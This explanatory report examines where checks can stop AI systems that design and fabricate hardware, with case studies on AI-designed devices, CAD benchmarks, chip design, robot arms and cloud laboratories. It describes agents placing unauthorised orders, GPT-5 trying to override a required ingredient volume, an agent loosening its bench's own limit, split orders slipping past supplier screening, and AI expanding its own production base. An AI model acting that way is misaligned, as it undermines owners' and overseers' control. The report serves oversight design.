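# Controls on AI Systems That Design and Build Physical Hardware

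## What does it take for an AI system to build something, and where can it be stopped?

Controls on AI systems that design and build physical hardware are checks between a design and the finished object. The company that develops the AI model, the person who lets it spend money, the factory that receives the order, and the maker of the machine that produces the object each hold some of these checks. The subject covers all fabrication, which means making a physical object from a design, whether by printing, machining, assembly, chemical or biological synthesis, or chip manufacture.

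Software has run laboratory equipment for decades. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control instruments directly, in 1990. Language models have since made such systems far more general. These models can work as agents, AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as sending files, spending money or operating machines. In autumn 2026, two OpenAI employees used the company's GPT-6 Astra model to design a small device for talking to OpenAI's coding agent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件*, reported that the design took less than a week. A contract manufacturer, a company that builds products to other people's designs, then made a small batch of prototypes in under a month. Astra's design did not account for some of the manufacturer's limits, and the device would need several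 more rounds of review before mass production.

### From a request to a lamp

A desk lamp with a dimmer, a 3D-printed base and its own small circuit board contains nothing dangerous, but building a dangerous device would involve much the same steps.

Suppose someone asks for a lamp that dims and runs off a phone charger. The designer, human or AI, has to turn that request into numbers: how much light, what voltage, how hot the base may get, and how far the arm may reach before the lamp tips over. These numbers are the specification, and the finished lamp is later tested against them. *JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the University of Georgia that does this for circuit boards. When a person asked for a notch filter, a circuit that removes one frequency from a signal, the agent set the specification itself (cut 60 Hz mains hum by at least 40 decibels and leave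 other frequencies alone) and wrote a program of four pass-or-fail checks to test the board.

The next step is to make the drawings. A computer-aided design (CAD) model describes the base, arm and shade in three dimensions. The circuit needs a schematic, which shows how the parts connect, and then a layout, which fixes where the parts and copper tracks go. OpenAI says Astra can lay out a board in KiCad, a free program for this work (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

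The layout yields a parts list, or bill of materials. An automated assembly line needs more detail than "10k resistor", which is enough for an engineer. JLCPCB, a large circuit board manufacturer, asks in its checklist *Files Needed for PCB Assembly* for each part's value, package size and manufacturer's part number, along with a label that ties the part to its place on the board.

Then the drawings have to become files that machines can follow. For the board these are:

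- Gerber files, which describe each layer of the board: where the copper goes, where to leave it exposed, where to put solder paste.
- A drill file, with the position and size of every hole.
- A placement file, also called a centroid file, with the coordinates and rotation of every component.

The lamp's base is made differently. The designer exports the CAD model, often as an STL file, which describes the object's surface in triangles, according to the Library of Congress's *STL (STereoLithography) File Format Family*. A University of Maryland guide explains that the newer 3MF format can also hold units, colours, materials and printer settings. A program called a slicer cuts the shape into layers and works out the path of the printer's nozzle, according to *STL File Format*, by the manufacturing company Xometry. The slicer usually produces G-code, a long list of instructions for the printer.

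Much of the information about the object's purpose is lost by the time the machine file is produced. A reader can tell from the specification that the object is a lamp, but the G-code consists of thousands of lines of coordinates, so a late check requires inferring the purpose from shapes and movements. One advantage of checking late is that the machine file has to describe the real object for the machine to make it, whereas people can lie in a written request.

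Ordering takes little more than uploading the files. *Releasing a Board for Manufacture*, Maldonado's guide for a Stanford student engineering group, describes sending the Gerber and drill files to a board maker, a few of the same Gerber files to a company that cuts stencils for the solder paste, and the parts list to a distributor. The bare board arrives in about a week. Alternatively, JLCPCB will do the whole job. Its system matches the parts list against a stock of more than 440,000 components and often returns a price within seconds. To order the lamp's board this way, an agent would need an account, a means of payment and a delivery address, but not a workshop.

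At the factory, one machine spreads solder paste through the stencil, another places the components on the board, and an oven melts the solder. A person or robot still has to fit the board into the base, thread the cable and attach the arm.

The lamp then flickers at low brightness, so the designer measures the fault, changes a part and orders again. *pcbGPT* (2026), which describes a system that drafts schematics from plain-language requirements, reports that small circuit errors often appear only in a physical prototype. An AI system works in a closed loop when it can design something, have it made, measure the result and revise the design, with no person needed between the steps. King makes the same distinction for laboratories, where automated equipment makes a "self-driving laboratory" only once the software also chooses the next experiment from the results of the last.

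The Georgia agent nearly completed a full design-and-build cycle. It printed, assembled and tested its filter in 2 hours 39 minutes without anyone working at the bench. The board reduced the 60 Hz signal by 50.6 decibels, well beyond the requirement, but let too little signal through at very low frequencies. The agent traced this to the electrical load on the filter's output, changed the resistors and capacitors, and drew a second board, which it had not yet built. A person had read and approved the plan before the first board was made, so one human step remained between design and fabrication. Zhou and colleagues intend to remove that step once the system is mature, so that the stated need alone will start the work.

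### Where a check could sit

Someone could stop the lamp at seven or more points along its route. The suppliers in the table include board makers, parts distributors, cloud laboratories and foundries. Cloud laboratories are automated laboratories that customers operate remotely by specifying experiments in software. Foundries make chips to other companies' designs.

| Point of control | Who holds it | What a check there could ask |
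|---|---|---|
| The AI model | Its developer | Should the model help to design this at all? |
| The agent's permissions | Whoever runs the agent | May it send this file, start this machine or place this order without asking? |
| The payment | The account's owner, the bank | Does the sum fit the limit, and does the owner know about it? |
| The supplier | Board maker, distributor, contract manufacturer, cloud laboratory, foundry | Who is ordering, and is the item dangerous or restricted? |
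| The machine | Its maker or owner | Does this file describe something the machine should refuse? |
| The restricted input | The seller of a controlled part or material | Does this buyer have a licence or a good reason? |
| Delivery | Carrier, customs, recipient | Is the parcel going to the person and place the supplier approved? |

A lamp needs no restricted parts or materials, since its LEDs and resistors are on sale everywhere. For other objects, such inputs may matter most, because a part or material with few sellers can be controlled even when everything else about the design is easy to obtain.

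How many of the rows apply depends on who owns the machines. The Georgia agent ordered nothing during its run, as the components and a blank board were already on the bench. There was therefore no supplier to question the order, no payment to block and no parcel to hold. Those checks could only have applied earlier, when the laboratory bought its equipment and stock. The AI model's developer also had limited control. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but Zhou and colleagues note that they can swap in another language model because the bench's code and records do not depend on a particular one. A refusal built into one model protects against misuse of the bench only while the bench's owner keeps using that model, or another that refuses the same things.

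The remaining controls are on permissions and the machines, and the bench has many of them. The person who approved the plan typed "I checked your plan, I agree, pls continue." No program may move or heat a machine without explicit permission. The software caps the arm's speed and the heater's temperature, and blocks any new action until the agent has written down its goal, its plan and the condition for stopping. A log records every step, and someone stands at the emergency stop throughout.

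Nearly all of this protects the equipment and the people near it. No limit in the code depends on what the finished board is for, so a person could have questioned its purpose only when approving the plan. The agent also wrote the programs that drive the machines, and it works in the code repository that holds the bench's control software. The printer's application refuses boards that are too uneven, and the agent itself relaxed that limit between stages because fresh ink had raised the surface. This was sensible engineering, but a limit of this kind guards well against mistakes and much less well against an agent or owner that wants to remove it. A control meant to withstand both has to be kept where the agent and the owner can't edit it.

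Permission to spend money raises a similar design question, because a person's review is a check only if the order waits for their answer. *Flowr* (2026) describes a purchasing agent for supermarket chains that works out quantities, picks suppliers and drafts orders for a person to review and approve. The draft goes to that person and, at the same time, to a second agent that deals with the supplier.

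Outside suppliers also add a useful delay. A week between order and delivery gives an owner time to notice a strange charge and cancel. Prototypes often fail, so a person who relies on outside suppliers will usually have to order again, which gives the suppliers more than one chance to notice something suspicious. Making a board on a private bench in an afternoon removes both the delay and the suppliers' repeated chances to notice a problem.

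### Three concerns that need different controls

People often have different worries about AI and fabrication, and a control that addresses one may do nothing about another.

One concern is misuse, in which a person uses an AI agent to get a dangerous object made and the agent does what they ask. Spending limits and approval buttons don't prevent this, because the user would approve. Someone else has to do the checking, such as the model's developer, a supplier or the seller of a restricted material.

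Another case is the agent that orders or builds something nobody authorised. Suppose the lamp's owner asks for one circuit board and the agent buys five hundred because the unit price is lower, or finds a part out of stock and opens an account with a supplier the owner has never heard of. Nobody meant harm, and the goods are harmless. The supplier sees a genuine customer with a valid card, so the spending limit, the approval and the log have to catch the error, and the owner wants them to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* makes the same distinction for cyberattacks. It says that a capable model could cause harm through unauthorised actions "even in the absence of a malicious user", and that this can happen during internal development as well as after release. If so, checks on outside customers come too late for part of the problem, and developers also need controls on the agents they use internally.

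The remaining concern is that AI systems might expand their own physical base. They need chips, data centres and electricity, and for now people decide how much of each to provide. If AI systems came to design the chips, order the equipment and run the factories, people could lose control of that decision without any single step looking alarming. OpenAI wrote in November 2026, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, that its models "are quickly improving the chips that power AI", including the company's own Jalapeño chip. This is design work, and a factory still has to make the chip. How far the process could go without people depends largely on closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a production system can make for itself. Checking individual orders would not address this concern well, since each order might be lawful, harmless and properly approved. Someone would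 have to monitor the orders as a whole, or control the few inputs that the system could not make for itself.

King, who is enthusiastic about automated science, warns that it could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions". This could result from a malicious user or an agent's own error, and the remedy depends on the cause.

### Checking the customer and checking the order

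A supplier can screen both customers and orders. Customer screening checks who is ordering and whether they have a legitimate purpose. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC, and other trades have adopted the term. Order screening checks whether the item ordered is dangerous or restricted, regardless of who orders it.

Order screening and customer screening each cover a gap in the other. If a newly formed company with a false address buys ordinary chemicals or machine parts, order screening passes the purchase because nothing in it is on a list, but customer screening might not. If a thief takes over a respected university's account and orders something restricted, customer screening passes the university, and only screening the item would raise an alarm. The same is true of a trusted employee with bad intentions, or an agent that goes wrong while logged in under its owner's name. But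 if that agent orders five hundred harmless lamp boards, both kinds of screening will pass the order, and only the owner's own limits could stop it.

Order screening also fails when no supplier sees enough of the object, as in a split order, where a customer orders a restricted item as separate pieces. Suppliers cannot treat splitting itself as suspicious, because honest customers do it routinely. When Maldonado's students order a board, one company receives the copper pattern, another the openings in a stencil, and a third a list of components to supply. If the students were making the lamp, its base would come from a printer elsewhere, and none of these companies would know they were helping to make a lamp.

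The board maker in that guide checks each design with an automatic tool that takes about ten minutes. The tool checks whether the factory can make the board, looking for faults such as a missing outline or a hole without its ring of copper. It does not check what the board is for. A company that handles the whole assembly is better placed to judge that. JLCPCB receives the layout, parts list and placement file together, and an employee reviews the order after the software has finished. An engineer with all three files could often make a fair guess at what the circuit does. If the order were split, the suppliers would have to pool what they had each received, and competing companies have little reason to share their customers' designs.

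## How much of the work of designing and building a device can AI do today?

AI systems can now design a simple electronic device. People still have to correct the design before a factory can produce it in quantity, and people or ordinary factory machines do nearly all of the building. The most complete public example is a small device that GPT-6 Astra designed for talking to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

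### OpenAI's device test

OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published on 3 November 2026, presents the device as part of a wider effort to use the company's models in mechanical and electrical engineering. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI wanted to know whether Astra could produce a device without anyone directly changing its work.

Astra first decided what the device had to do. It designed the outside, drawing on games, toys, and a recent OpenAI collaboration with the keyboard maker Work Louder. It designed the case and the internal structure that holds the components in place, chose the electronic components, and laid out a circuit board to fit inside. It also designed the user interface and wrote the firmware (the software that runs on the device) and the code that connects the device to Codex.

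In many companies, that work would take an industrial designer, a mechanical engineer, an electrical engineer and a programmer. The two OpenAI employees did it with Astra in under a week, as a side project. They aimed to avoid making direct changes but could still give instructions, reject a result and ask for another, and 凤凰网 does not report how often they did so. The test is good evidence that Astra can produce all the files for a simple device, but weaker evidence that someone without engineering experience could have got the same files from it.

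Making the prototypes took longer than designing them, so a faster model would shorten only the smaller part of the schedule.

Besides the manufacturer's limits, Astra sometimes neglected tolerances (how far a real dimension may stray from the one on the drawing) and the details workers need to assemble the device. These faults affect manufacturing and wouldn't show in a picture of the device. A manufacturer making a few prototypes can work around them by filing down a tight part or asking the customer what a drawing means, but the same faults would stop a production line making thousands of units.

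OpenAI's hardware and infrastructure teams also use its models for everyday jobs, such as editing CAD models, preparing manufacturing drawings, setting up simulations and reviewing designs. The hardware team's use, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), has grown 23-fold since February. The figure doesn't measure the quality of the results.

Anthropic has run a similar exercise with Diode Computers. *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. It chose the components, routed the boards, modelled printable cases and wrote the firmware. It also kept track of clearances, antenna placement and the fit between board and case, details similar to those Astra sometimes missed.

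### What the design benchmarks measure

Measuring how often AI gets a design right takes more than a few showcase devices. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, are better suited to this. OpenAI reported its progress on one called BenchCAD.

*BenchCAD* (2026) describes the first version of a test for AI models, which contained 17,900 short programs that draw industrial parts from 106 families, such as gears, springs and brackets. In about half of the families, the dimensions follow published engineering standards. A model might have to write a program that draws the part shown in a picture, or make a specified change to an existing program.

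BenchCAD scored this version by how much the model's part overlaps the correct one. Software divides space into small cubes, counts the cubes that both parts fill, and divides by the number that at least one fills, so a perfect copy scores 1.

A part can score high on overlap and still lack the features that matter most. Suppose a plate is 100 mm long, 50 mm wide and 5 mm thick, with four screw holes 4 mm across. The holes remove only about 250 of the plate's 25,000 cubic millimetres, so a model that omits all four still scores about 0.99, even though the plate can't be screwed to anything. A May 2026 blog post about the project, also titled *BenchCAD*, reported similar failures in practice: models usually got the outline roughly right but left out screw threads and rounded edges. They did worst at editing an existing part, which is most of what engineers do.

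The scores then rose quickly. By September, Stevenson (2026) was asking in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* whether AI was nearing perfect accuracy on the test. A harder version, BenchCAD 2.0, followed on 12 October. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) explain in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* that it adds building parts and assemblies from dimensioned engineering drawings, and reconstructing objects from rendered views. The model can work as an agent in an isolated computer environment, and software compares its result with the correct geometry. The benchmark also tests whether a model can identify the connections on a circuit board.

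On BenchCAD 2.0, Astra averaged 0.594 at its highest reasoning setting, and a newer internal OpenAI model averaged 0.875, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI has not shared details of the newer model. An average of 0.594 could come from many nearly right parts or from a mixture of perfect and useless ones, so it does not mean that 59% of the designs would work.

Anthropic's latest model made a similar jump on a later version, BenchCAD 2.1. Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, compared with 0.444 for Fable 5.1 in the same set-up. With the benchmark's standard software, Fable 5.2 scored 0.754. Stevenson credits part of the gain to the model's ability to inspect its work, recognise that a layout is failing and start again. Because the benchmark versions and the software differ, these scores don't show whether Anthropic's model or OpenAI's internal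 one is better.

Chen and colleagues, who work at the company gNucleus AI, built a stricter test of 100 tasks. The agent has to deliver an editable model in FreeCAD, a free design program, and software then checks both the shape and the named dimensions. If *g* is the score for shape and *s* the score for dimensions, both between 0 and 1, the task score is

2*gs* / (*g* + *s*).

This formula pulls the score towards the lower of the two numbers. On a connector with 44 dimensions, Fable 5.1 got every dimension right (*s* = 1) but matched the overall shape poorly (*g* = 0.265), so it scored only 0.42. If either number is zero, the task scores zero.

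The best results among 13 combinations of model and agent software, as of 24 September 2026, were:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Best average score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a part from a written description | 30 | 55.48% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Create a part, then produce an edited version | 30 | 44.37% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing | 40 | 84.66% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
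| All tasks | 100 | 61.03% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Astra's overall score was 56.87%. About 30% of all attempts scored zero, and every system scored zero on five tasks, all of which were create-and-edit tasks. Scores on these tasks are low partly because the agent has to get two models right, and a zero on either one makes the combined score zero. An attempt can also score zero when most of it is correct. Opus 5.5 got 74 of 86 dimensions right on a plate with a lattice of triangular openings, but scored zero because the rules allow fewer than ten errors. Fable 5.1 drew the same plate almost perfectly. These results predate Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's report on its internal model, and today's best systems would probably do better.

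The whole run with Astra cost $318, or about three dollars a part, and each part took about 14 minutes. At that price, many attempts per part are affordable, but they help only if a person or program can pick out the good one. In a benchmark, the scoring software does this by comparing each attempt with a correct answer. A new part has no correct answer to compare with, so its designer has to rely on simulation, inspection or a physical prototype.

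Some newer benchmarks therefore test whether a design works. *CAD-bench* has 17 tasks, ranging from basic solids to threaded parts that must screw together and gear trains that must turn, and some of its checks simulate the motion. *CADEngBench* (August 2026) found that models struggled with precise assembly and with edits that affect how a part works. Models showed much the same weaknesses in OpenAI's device test.

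### From bought parts to outside suppliers

*Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part* (Keil, 2026) describes LuxoBench, a test in which Christian Keil, who works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asked Astra, Fable 5.1 and SpaceX's Grok 4.6 to help him build an interactive desk lamp. He found that leading models can draw the parts, design a custom circuit board, find components to buy and explain how to assemble everything. He concluded that the models by themselves are "still not quite ready for primetime hardware engineering". This is one engineer's judgement of one kind of product, and it doesn't include a success rate. His employer invests in both AI and manufacturing companies, so it stands to gain if readers believe that AI design will soon be superhuman and that the remaining physical work will be valuable.

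Keil explains why hardware is hard by sorting the work into four levels, each of which requires skills that the previous one does not.

The first level uses only parts that anyone can buy. The designer has to choose parts that work together and are in stock. Even experienced teams have trouble with this. In 2006, SpaceX delayed an engine test of its Falcon 1 rocket because it needed a capacitor, a tiny electrical component, that was in stock only at a shop about 6,000 miles from the launch site. Astra's device seems to have met this level, since the manufacturer built it.

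Custom parts are harder because a drawing doesn't show how to make them. To cut a bracket from metal, a machinist chooses the starting block, how to clamp it, which tools to use and the path they follow. Two machinists can choose differently and produce slightly different parts. A designer who knows what a particular shop can do will avoid shapes that it can't cut or mould reliably. Astra sometimes failed to avoid such shapes.

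The third level is assembly, where parts that are each acceptable can fail to fit together. Engineers call this tolerance stack-up, and a lamp base shows how it works. Suppose the base has a cavity 30.0 mm deep, and four printed parts sit in it one on top of another: a holder for a weight (12.0 mm), a spacer (8.0 mm), a tray for the circuit board (5.5 mm) and a button plate (4.0 mm). On the drawing they fit, with a small gap:

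30.0 − (12.0 + 8.0 + 5.5 + 4.0) = 0.5 mm.

Now suppose the manufacturer can hold each of the five dimensions to within 0.2 mm. In the worst case the cavity is 0.2 mm too shallow and every part is 0.2 mm too thick:

29.8 − (12.2 + 8.2 + 5.7 + 4.2) = −0.5 mm.

The stack is half a millimetre taller than the cavity, so the lid won't close, although every part would pass inspection. In the opposite case, there is a 1.5 mm gap and the parts rattle.

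Such extremes are rare if the five errors are independent, because positive and negative errors tend to partly cancel. Engineers often estimate the likely variation by taking the square root of the sum of the squared errors, here √(5 × 0.2²), or about 0.45 mm. That is just under the 0.5 mm gap, so nearly every lamp would close. But errors from one machine are often related. A printer that lays down slightly too much plastic makes the parts thicker and the cavity shallower. If this shifts each dimension by only 0.15 mm, the stack is 30.1 mm tall, the cavity is 29.85 mm deep, and every lamp in the batch fails.

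A good designer might leave a larger gap and fill it with a foam pad. To see the need for this, the designer has to know what the factory's machines do, which the CAD file doesn't show. A benchmark that only compares shapes with a reference would give the original lamp base full marks, because every dimension on the drawing is correct. An AI system could therefore score well on BenchCAD and still design a device with faults like those in OpenAI's. It could learn to avoid many of these faults if manufacturers gave it their machine limits and measurements from earlier batches.

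Keil's last level is working with other outside suppliers, who provide parts or sub-assemblies too complex for the designer to make. People then have to pass on requirements, agree schedules and deal with late deliveries. OpenAI's test had one contract manufacturer and a small batch, so it provides little evidence about this level.

These difficulties also have a safety benefit. A supplier's engineer who writes back to say that a wall is too thin has looked closely at the design and had a chance to notice a safety problem. As models learn to send files that need no questions, suppliers will have fewer of these chances unless they deliberately create them.

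### Chips

Chip design is further from a finished product than circuit board design. Engineers describe a chip's logic in code, test it in simulation, turn it into a network of transistors, and set the position of every transistor and wire. They then send the final files to a foundry, a step called tapeout. The foundry makes the chip, and the engineers find out whether it works.

OpenAI's models have contributed to a finished chip, Jalapeño. It is the company's first, and is meant for running trained AI models, not training new ones. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI helped the team get from initial design to tapeout in nine months. The models helped optimise the arithmetic circuits, which let the engineers fit more computing power into the chip. In November, OpenAI described the models' changes to the circuits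 as "expert-level design improvements" and said it was applying the same approach to hardware from the chipmaker AMD.

People and other companies did a great deal of the work. OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom, an established chip designer, contributed specialist knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, manufactures the chip on an advanced process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which ran its own benchmark on Jalapeño with OpenAI's engineers, believes the claims that AI sped up the design, but notes that OpenAI also spent a lot of money, made pragmatic design choices and had a very strong team. Nobody has published a comparison that separates what the models contributed during the nine months from what the team did.

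Much work remains after a design is finished. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that Jalapeño had gone "from design to production in nine months". According to the August account, those nine months ended at tapeout, and OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production, with deployment due to begin by the end of the year.

OpenAI's November account also covers RISC-V, a free public standard for the basic instructions that a processor's core carries out. As well as improving existing RISC-V cores, OpenAI had its models design one from a specification, as a test of end-to-end chip design. This is harder than improving the arithmetic circuits in Jalapeño, because the model has no human design to build on. But a core can be far smaller than an AI chip, and a model could have learned from the many public RISC-V designs. A complete chip also needs memory, power and connections to the outside world.

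Even if an AI system designs a flawless core, it still depends on the few foundries that can manufacture advanced chips, and no model has reduced that dependence. AI can, however, write faster software for existing chips. According to OpenAI, AI-written programs for selected parts of one language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster on the Jalapeño chip than programs written by human experts.

### Robot arms

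A device's parts have to be assembled, and general AI models have recently become much better at moving robots. Earlier language models mostly made plans. In Google's 2022 SayCan system, a model broke the task of cleaning up a spill into steps, such as fetching a rag and going to the spill, and other software moved the robot. OpenAI's Astra model can itself specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

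An OpenAI employee, Thijs Simonian, gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By its fifth attempt, Astra had painted a good likeness. It also briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specifically for robots.

Speed is a serious limit. Astra has to pause for seconds before its next movement, so it cannot react to a part that slips. "Currently it's not very useful," the Yale researcher Haoxiang You told Williams, but added that the model had shocked people in the field. Other researchers are divided on whether a general model will eventually replace specialised ones or still need a small, fast model on board the robot.

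Touch may matter more for building devices. GPT-6 did well at coarse tasks but succeeded only 10% of the time at puzzle tasks that needed precise contact and force control, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026). Assembling a device by hand consists largely of this kind of contact, such as pressing a connector into place, sliding a board into its slots or feeding a cable through a hole. An error of a millimetre, which a painting can tolerate, often ruins a connector. Factories avoid this problem by using machines that repeat one programmed movement, which works well for placing components on a board but badly for building an object that nobody has built before.

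OpenAI is betting that its general models will improve. In November it disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers to its main research group, because models such as Astra had turned out to work on robots directly (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The company still plans to build a humanoid robot.

### A verdict for each step

The table rates each step by the best evidence so far. "AI alone" means a model did the step without a person changing its work, even if people set the task or approved the plan.

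| Step | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write the specification | AI alone | Astra decided what its device had to do, and the University of Georgia's bench agent set its own pass-or-fail checks |
| Choose parts to buy | AI alone, for a prototype | A manufacturer was able to build from Astra's choices |
| Draw a single part | AI with human correction | The best models are often right, but fail too often to go unchecked |
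| Edit an existing design | AI with human correction | Create-and-edit tasks had the lowest scores in the tests by Chen and colleagues |
| Lay out a circuit board | AI alone, for a simple prototype | Both Astra and the Georgia agent did this |
| Prepare a device for mass production | AI with human correction | Astra missed machine limits, tolerances and assembly details |
| Order parts and manage several suppliers | Not shown | No test followed an agent through the whole process |
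| Assemble the device | Not shown, except for a small board | The Georgia agent assembled a board on a prepared bench, but general models do badly at precise contact |
| Test the device and revise the design | AI alone, as far as a new drawing | The Georgia agent found its own fault but had not built the corrected board |
| Improve circuits within a chip | AI with human correction | Jalapeño contains such circuits, and a large human team designed the chip around them |
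| Design a processor core | AI alone, as a design | OpenAI's models worked from a specification, but a working chip is a separate step |
| Manufacture a chip | Not shown | Foundries do this |

Assembly is missing because models are still bad at it, while ordering is missing mainly because the people running the tests had no reason to give that step to the AI. Placing an order is a small further step for an agent that can already produce the files, so owners and suppliers have reason to settle their rules for AI orders before anyone demonstrates the whole process.

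## What can an AI system do in a cloud laboratory, and what do the laboratories check?

Cloud laboratories are better prepared for orders from AI systems than most suppliers, because they already receive instructions as software. In the best-documented case, a language model designed tens of thousands of biochemical mixtures for a laboratory in Boston and used each round of results to plan the next. People still wrote the robots' programs, bought the ingredients and loaded the machines.

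### How a remote experiment runs

The start-up Transcriptic, founded in 2012, later became Strateos and described itself as the first robotic cloud laboratory. Its experiments ran inside clear plastic enclosures about the size of a parking space, each with around 20 devices, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). A Guardian reporter later saw magnetic conveyor belts at Strateos carry samples to the right enclosure, where robot arms put them in place.

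*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025), a case study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes how a customer uses a cloud laboratory. The customer opens an account with personal details, a company or university affiliation and a means of payment. The customer then plans the experiment in detail using the laboratory's software, and either sends in samples or chooses materials that the laboratory keeps in stock. The software translates the plan into code for the robots, which run the experiment. Many laboratories show the data in near real time and let the customer adjust the instructions along the way. The customer then downloads the results, and the laboratory may also ship back whatever the experiment made.

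A cloud laboratory's customer has to plan every step of an experiment in advance. D.J. Kleinbaum of Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the main providers, told a workshop that this puts off many scientists, who are used to adjusting an experiment while it runs (National Academies, *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*, 2024). It is less of an obstacle for a language model, which has no such habit and is good at writing out complete plans.

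These laboratories still need people in the building. Kleinbaum said that technicians work alongside the robots, and Emerald Cloud Lab's *Traditional Labs Present Barriers to Experimentation* advertises more than 150 instruments and an on-site team of scientists to deal with any that go wrong.

### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

Cell-free protein synthesis is a way to make proteins without growing living cells. Scientists break cells open and keep the mixture of protein-making molecules that comes out, called lysate. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, plus salts, amino acids and a source of energy. The method lets scientists test new proteins quickly, but the ingredients are expensive and interact in ways that are hard to predict.

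OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, to try to make a standard test protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it a mixture has produced. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes the work.

GPT-5 designed its experiments for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures, four times each, and the other wells held standards and controls. Software checked every design against a fixed template, including whether the ingredients were in stock, the volumes were allowed and the controls were in place. Designs that passed became instructions for Ginkgo's robots, a row of carts that each hold one instrument and pass plates along a track. The robots filled the wells, kept the plates warm,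 usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the data, recorded its interpretation in a laboratory notebook and designed the next round.

The six rounds used 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures. The whole project used more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in six months, or about 200 new mixtures a day. From the fourth round, GPT-5 also had a computer, internet access and the paper describing the previous record.

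| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choose the mixtures | GPT-5 |
| Check that a design could run | Validation software |
| Write the protocols for the robots | Ginkgo staff |
| Suggest new ingredients | GPT-5 |
| Buy the new ingredients | The human team, where they were on sale |
| Prepare ingredients, load and unload the machines | Ginkgo staff |
| Fill, warm and measure the plates | Robots |
| Interpret the results and plan the next round | GPT-5 |
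| Test the best mixtures in larger tubes | Ginkgo staff, by hand |

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. The $422 figure comes from the tests run by hand in tubes, where mixtures get more oxygen and usually produce more protein than in small wells.

GPT-5 was not responsible for all of the saving. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. For the earlier recipe this was

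$1,676 / 2.4 g = $698 per gram.

The new mixture yielded 3.04 grams a litre, so the ingredients for a litre must have cost about $1,283, about 23% less than before. The yield had risen by 27%. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, and the new experiments used less of both. Every standard reaction used the same amounts of lysate and DNA, and GPT-5 varied the other ingredients. By the paper's cost figures, those other ingredients account for only about $65 of the $393 saved on each litre.

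The model's contribution is easier to see in the yield, since its mixtures made more protein from less lysate and DNA. But people also helped raise the yield. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved how they prepared the lysate and changed the DNA template. Smith and colleagues also took the older recipe's results from the paper that introduced it, so the comparison is between results from two laboratories. The fifth round is clearer evidence of the model's contribution, because the set-up was much the same as in the fourth and GPT-5 still found cheaper, more productive mixtures.

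The recipe may not work for other proteins. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others, a standard laboratory test detected only six, although a more sensitive method detected nine.

Only two of the 480 plates had a fundamental design flaw. In one, a unit conversion error left the wells with only two sugars. In the other, GPT-5 tried to override the required volume of a base ingredient to make room for others, and the validation software let the design through. The team then changed the software to prevent this. Much of the low error rate is due to the software screening out faulty designs. Some always failed the check, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed.

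The tightest restriction on GPT-5 was that it could only choose the amounts of ingredients from a set list, for one kind of experiment that people had already programmed. Anything else would have required a person to write a new protocol and probably buy new materials. Smith and colleagues chose this arrangement to keep the model focused on biology rather than on debugging robot code. It also works as a strong safety control, because a request outside the permitted range can't run.

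Other projects are removing that restriction because setting up an experiment on a laboratory robot is slow. AutoLabs, an AI system at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), does the job that Ginkgo's staff did by hand. It turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a particular robot, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

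OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that models able to improve laboratory protocols "may have implications for biosecurity", which it assesses under its own safety framework. It also noted that people had to supervise changes to the protocol and handle the ingredients.

### A laboratory that printed its own missing part

GPT-5 worked with equipment that people had already set up. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Toronto and Amsterdam, running on GPT-6 Astra, that can also add to the equipment. The system is given a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and details of the devices. It builds a simulated copy of the room, works out what the laboratory can't yet do, and develops the missing abilities in simulation before trying them on real robots.

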